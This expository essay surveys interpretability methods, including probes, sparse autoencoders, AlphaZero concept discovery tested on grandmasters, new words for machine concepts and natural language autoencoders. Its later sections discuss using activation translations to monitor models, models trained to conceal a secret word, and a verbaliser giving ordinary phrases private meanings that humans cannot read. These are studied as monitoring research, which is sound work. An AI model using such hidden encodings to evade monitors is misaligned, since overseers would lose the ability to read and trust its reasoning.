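Jiang found this pattern in small networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, or whether a string so far contained an odd number of 1s. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' accuracy on the task itself by nearly a third, even though the information was still there.

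A stronger test deletes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Deleting many directions will damage any network, so Jiang also deleted equal numbers of random ones for comparison. The repeated deletion reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. In one of the models, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.02 per cent. A researcher who stopped after that one deletion would have concluded that the model didn't use the information, even though it depended on it almost completely.

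Even this test doesn't isolate a concept. If zebras and tigers are the only striped animals in the photographs, deleting everything that predicts stripes will also delete much of what identifies zebras and tigers. The network may then fail to recognise them even if it never used stripes to do so. Jiang also notes that the deletion might leave behind information in a form no linear probe can read.

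Changing the concept is more informative than removing it. A researcher could shift the network's activation for a horse towards "striped" and check that its answer moves towards "zebra" while its ability to tell cats from dogs stays the same. But a successful result can also mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an alteration produced the expected change by activating a pathway that the network didn't normally use.

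### Searching without labels

The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz has suggested that SETI could avoid choosing its targets in advance. In what Walkowicz calls "signal agnostic searching", a program sorts data into whatever groups naturally form, and researchers investigate anything that fits none of them. Scientific American's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Find Alien Intelligence?* warns that this still depends on what people and their programs count as different.

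In *Systematic Serendipity*, Giles and Walkowicz (2018) searched the Kepler space telescope's records of stars' brightness and flagged less than 4 per cent of each batch as unusual. Their program had no list of star types, but it compared the stars using 60 measurements that researchers had designed, several of them because they separated known types well. A star that was odd in a way those measurements didn't capture would have looked ordinary. They checked the method on Boyajian's Star. Volunteers had already noticed its irregular dimming, which dust probably explains.

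Different methods also find different things. Croft describes a search that trained three programs on the same objects, using images, brightness over time and a table of measurements. Objects that stood out in one program's results often did not in another's. In a separate radio search, a program reduced about 100 billion snippets of data to a manageable number, partly by comparing them with simulated signals. People then inspected about 20,000 snippets by eye and rejected all of them as possible signs of alien technology.

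Sparse autoencoders, which learn their own dictionary of features, are the nearest equivalent in interpretability. If the dictionary listed the network's real concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should learn nearly the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They then matched each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary with its best available partner in the other's. Each entry has one direction that detects the feature and another that adds it back when rebuilding the activation. They counted an entry as shared if both directions matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

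The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 entries for a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the small model, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent dictionaries. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

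Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). An entry in a small dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, and a second autoencoder can break entries down further. For example, an entry for zebras might combine "striped" and "horse-shaped". Overlap between general and specific entries also creates a practical danger. As Paulo and Belrose explain, an entry for words starting with L may stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Someone using the first entry to find every word starting with L would miss "lion".

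*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the disagreement comes partly from dividing the same space in different ways. It reports that features that don't reappear individually still span, as a group, a subspace that does. Suppose one dictionary has four entries at right angles to each other, and a second has four equal mixtures of them with different plus and minus signs. Ignoring sign, every entry in the second has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every entry in the first. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so we would count all of them as unshared, even though both dictionaries can describe exactly the same activations.

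This helps locate a kind of information in a network. It doesn't help much with finding the network's own concepts, because that also requires a way to choose which directions within the shared region to call concepts. Rebuilding the activations accurately doesn't provide one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

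### How human labels come back

Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is a list of numbers. After the autoencoder has learned the entry, a person or a language model names what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common. The name is a phrase in a human language, so this step reintroduces human concepts.

Paulo and Belrose tested such names by checking how well each one separated 100 passages that activated its entry from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. Shared entries tended to score higher, but some unshared ones also scored very well. One entry, named "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865, although its partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* adds that automatic methods can produce plausible names even in random settings.

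A name can accurately describe a feature in one learned dictionary even if no other dictionary contains that feature. Similarly, postcodes and voting districts divide a country differently, and we can describe both accurately. But an accurate name does not prove that the network itself divides things up that way.

Names based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow or too broad. The entry that seemed to mean "stripes", because its top photographs showed zebras, tigers and cage bars, might respond to any repeated parallel edges, including those in ploughed fields and bookshelves. To find out, a researcher would have to label photographs of these things as striped or not and compare the labels with the entry's activity, which is the same work as building a test for a probe. The autoencoder still helps by leading the researcher to a question they might not have thought to ask.

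### Questions narrow enough to check

Kaplan's defence of the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight works better for probes than for SETI. Haqq-Misra cites an estimate that radio searches have covered about as small a share of the possible search space as a small swimming pool is of Earth's oceans, so finding nothing so far rules out very little. A researcher using a probe asks a much smaller question and can check the answer in several ways.

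Suppose a hospital worries that its skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles. A researcher could fit a probe for rulers and test it on harmless moles photographed with rulers and cancers photographed without them. If the probe works, the researcher can shift the activations towards "no ruler" and see whether the cancer scores fall. The researcher can also edit the rulers out of the photographs and check that the scores fall by a similar amount. For these tests, the classifier's concept of a ruler only has to be close enough to ours on the photographs that doctors take. The researcher doesn't need a complete list of the classifier's concepts, or even proof that its concept of a ruler is exactly the same as ours.

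SETI astronomers insert artificial signals into their data to find out which ones their programs would miss. If the probe finds nothing, the researcher can run a similar test by training a second classifier to rely on rulers and checking that the probe detects them there. If it does, its failure to find rulers in the hospital's classifier is better evidence that they don't matter, though the two classifiers might encode rulers differently.

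Webb's objection still applies to everything the researcher didn't test for. The classifier might ignore rulers and rely on the colour cast of one clinic's camera, which the probe for rulers would not detect.

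## Finding and teaching concepts that humans lack

The hospital researcher missed the camera's colour cast but could have thought of it and built a probe for it. That isn't possible for a concept no human has, because nobody could label examples of it. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates the problem with two overlapping circles. H contains human concepts and the knowledge and abilities that depend on them, and M contains the same for machines. A probe for a human concept can only find something in the overlap, M∩H. The machine-only concepts are in the rest of M, which Kim writes as M−H.

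The usual example of something in M−H is a move in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues, who include Kim, suggest that the move came from a general concept that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

A single brilliant move is weak evidence that a program has a new concept, because the program could have found the move by calculating further ahead with familiar ideas. The evidence would be stronger if a set of positions called for the same idea and people played those positions better after learning it.

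### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar ideas

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this kind in AlphaZero, the chess program in which McGrath and colleagues had found many human concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that must be useful and contain nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has the concept of a beak can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

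Like a linear probe, their method represents a concept as a list of weights. Schut and colleagues had no labelled examples to set the weights, so they used the choices that AlphaZero's search makes between ways the game could continue. The preferred continuation may have more of something than a rejected one, such as active pieces, or less of something, such as danger to a piece. In the first case, the weights *v* should satisfy

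*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation *t* moves into the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the rejected one. The second case reverses the inequality. Of all the lists that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which sets most of them to zero. Taken literally, the conditions would allow a list of nothing but zeros, so the preferred continuation has to win by some margin.

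Suppose an activation has only three numbers. Subtracting the rejected continuation's numbers from the preferred one's gives 2, 0 and −1 after one move, and 2, −2 and 1 after two. If the margin must be at least 1, the weights ½, 0 and 0 achieve it both times, and no other weights do so with a smaller total absolute value. The candidate concept is then whatever the first number tracks.

Schut and colleagues took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing those where two late versions of the program ranked different moves as best. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo chess scale, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Its advantage therefore came from something AlphaZero learned late in training, which was more likely to be new to people.

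They also had to decide which layers to search. In the last of the main layers, positions from AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The extra directions could reflect stranger positions rather than new concepts, although the raw descriptions of the boards varied slightly less in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also point to the later layers. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, they could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", though the network may have stored the same information in a form that was harder to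 read.

### Filtering the candidates

Like a probe, a list of 16,384 weights can fit almost any set of choices, even choices with no underlying concept. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions that met the candidate's conditions, which they called prototypes. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

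This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the rest, a student could learn from a few prototypes what would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes seem to have helped partly by teaching chess in general.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each candidate's list of weights from a limited number of directions found in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number from human games. They kept the candidate only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

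The novelty filter compares games, so it can label a plan as new when a grandmaster knows it well but seldom plays it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The most direct way to find out whether strong players already knew these ideas was to give them the positions.

### Four grandmasters

In one position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook at the edge of the board. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, on White's back row, and starts shifting its pieces to the other side. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

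They gave puzzles like this to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

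| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, meaning the amount by which luck would typically shift the average. That figure looks too small. By the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with this average and split can't have a standard error below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the gain would be more than twice the standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

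The larger problem is that the study describes no control group for the grandmasters. It divided the puzzles at random between the two tests, but AlphaZero's solutions may simply have taught the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A control group could have settled this by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The study made a comparison of this kind only for the student networks. Its results show that some of the world's best players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions. But with only four players, we can't tell how reliably the teaching works, and without controls we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts.

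These concepts may not be entirely new. In another puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop past e3, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brings the bishop back to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new part is the combination. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what its positions have in common.

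If the grandmasters did learn such concepts, they learned them from examples, much as Freudenthal hoped aliens would learn Lincos. This lends some support to the reply to Rescher that people could learn an alien science from a patient teacher even if they couldn't have discovered it. But the teacher and the pupils already had the board, the rules and the aim of the game in common.

### New words for machine concepts

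Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words such as "fork" and "pin". Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who study AI will need new words too, because existing ones don't fit machine concepts. A useful word must not be too specific, like a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, or too general, like "thing". It should also name something people are nearly ready to understand, which is why the chess study chose champions.

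A new word might also keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write the network's concept as "sentiment" with a small M, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

They tested the idea on a language model, which receives each word as a list of numbers. They added new words and adjusted only the numbers for those words, using pairs of responses in which one fitted the intended meaning better. One new word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could ask for such responses and study them.

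The words for length and variety teach the model human concepts. Only the word for the model's idea of a good response goes the other way, and even that word lets people invoke the concept without explaining it to them. In a later paper from 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but have a similar effect on the model. An explanation can therefore work as an instruction to a model without helping a person understand the concept.

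Hewitt and colleagues disagree with researchers who think new words are unnecessary because machines' concepts will come to match ours as models grow. They argue that the gap may narrow while machines approach human ability but should widen again once machines surpass it. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer, for reasons nobody can follow. The studies of convergence partly support them, since networks match each other and brains much more closely on broad categories than on fine distinctions.

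The objection that existing words can describe anything, if we use enough of them, is harder to answer. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This shows that new words are convenient, but not that we need them to understand AI, because anyone who has understood the long description can abbreviate it. The stronger claim in their title holds only if there are concepts that people fail to learn from any description. The plan with the queen on c1 might be one, but the researchers who struggled to describe it were not world champions, who might have described it better.

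A complete map of a network's internal mechanisms would be another way to do without new words. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which shows the connections between all its neurons but doesn't by itself explain how the worm works. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the diagram doesn't show exactly how strongly each neuron affects the next, whereas a network's weights do. But researchers already have every weight, and a description that complete is no easier to understand than the network itself.

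### Translating activations into English

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent years working towards such a map. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now prioritises research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. Translating activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

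Some tools for reading activations produce single words or choose from a list. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases by scoring candidate phrases against an activation. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, which allows much freer answers. But this training needs activations whose contents researchers already know something about, and nobody could supply the right answers for a concept that people lack.

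In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a way to train a model to explain activations without giving it correct explanations to learn from. They adapted two copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic explains in a plain-language account that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

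Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score reconstructions on the same scale that McGrath and colleagues used for graded chess concepts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. They first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser writes English because it started from English summaries and because training penalises it for straying too far from their style. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. In the same way, a library shelf mark leads a reader to exactly one book without revealing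 what the book is about.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this distinction from a closely related system built by Chalnev. The system's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. The explanations were therefore excellent for telling activations apart but less good for reporting particular facts about them.

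Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting what the model will do but contain more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation might get the right historical dynasty but name a king the original text never mentioned.

Chen traces part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose an activation is one number. One explanation fits activations that are +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Another fits activations that are 0 three-quarters of the time, +2 an eighth of the time and −2 an eighth of the time. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same average reward, whichever is right. Chen's method instead rewards an explanation for capturing the whole range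 of activations that fit it. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

### How researchers check the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some translations by editing them. They gave Claude a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". Before Claude wrote the second line, the verbaliser's text suggested a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two activations to Claude's activation. About half the time, the new line ended with the new rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house".

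This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the edit led to the predicted change in behaviour, but it leaves some doubt about what the activation represents. In another experiment, the researchers changed a text about which answers would earn a reward, and the model's answers changed accordingly. They took the text to express what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered activation may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would change the answers whether or not the original activation was a belief.

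Researchers can also check a translation against outside evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbaliser's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. These examples existed regardless of what the verbaliser wrote, so they are independent evidence for its explanation.

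A third way to check a method is to plant a secret in a model and see whether the method finds it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. Its method translated the difference between each model's activations and the original model's into text, and this revealed the concealed word in most cases. The method was worse than the best existing ones at detecting a broader kind of misbehaviour that training can cause.

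*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a verbaliser merely guesses at the text the model is reading and rewrites it. Three versions of a model concealed different words while reading the same text, and the verbaliser's output differed for each. The difference must therefore have come from the activations.

### A concept with no word

Secret words are the easiest test for a translator into English, because English already has a word for the answer. Given an activation like the one behind AlphaZero's queen move, a verbaliser might produce a long but accurate description, name the nearest human concept, such as "retreat", or leave the concept out. An omission would barely affect the reconstruction score. If the concept accounted for a thousandth of the variation in the activations, capturing it perfectly would raise a score of 0.8 to only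 0.801.

The verbaliser could also give an ordinary phrase a private meaning. Suppose it wrote "quiet confidence" whenever the wordless concept was present. The reconstructor could learn the connection and score well, while a human reader would assume the phrase had its ordinary meaning. If deleting the phrase changed the model's behaviour, that would confirm that the phrase mattered, but not that it meant quiet confidence. Hewitt and Kim found machine-only synonyms with their new words, which suggests this could happen in practice.

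A verbaliser is unlikely to invent a word, because the penalty that keeps its text readable also discourages words that were improbable in the original summaries. Relaxing the penalty might produce new words, but they would be useful to people only if people could learn their meanings. Researchers would then need examples to study and new cases to try, like those Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters.

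The same test could show whether a translation conveys a concept. Researchers could teach a language model an unnamed category from an invented card game, confirm that the model uses it, and give one group of people the verbaliser's description. A second group would see examples of the category instead, and a third would see examples chosen at random. All three groups would then sort new hands of cards. If the first group sorted them nearly as the model does, the description would have conveyed the concept. If only the second group did, people could learn the concept, but the description would have failed to convey it.
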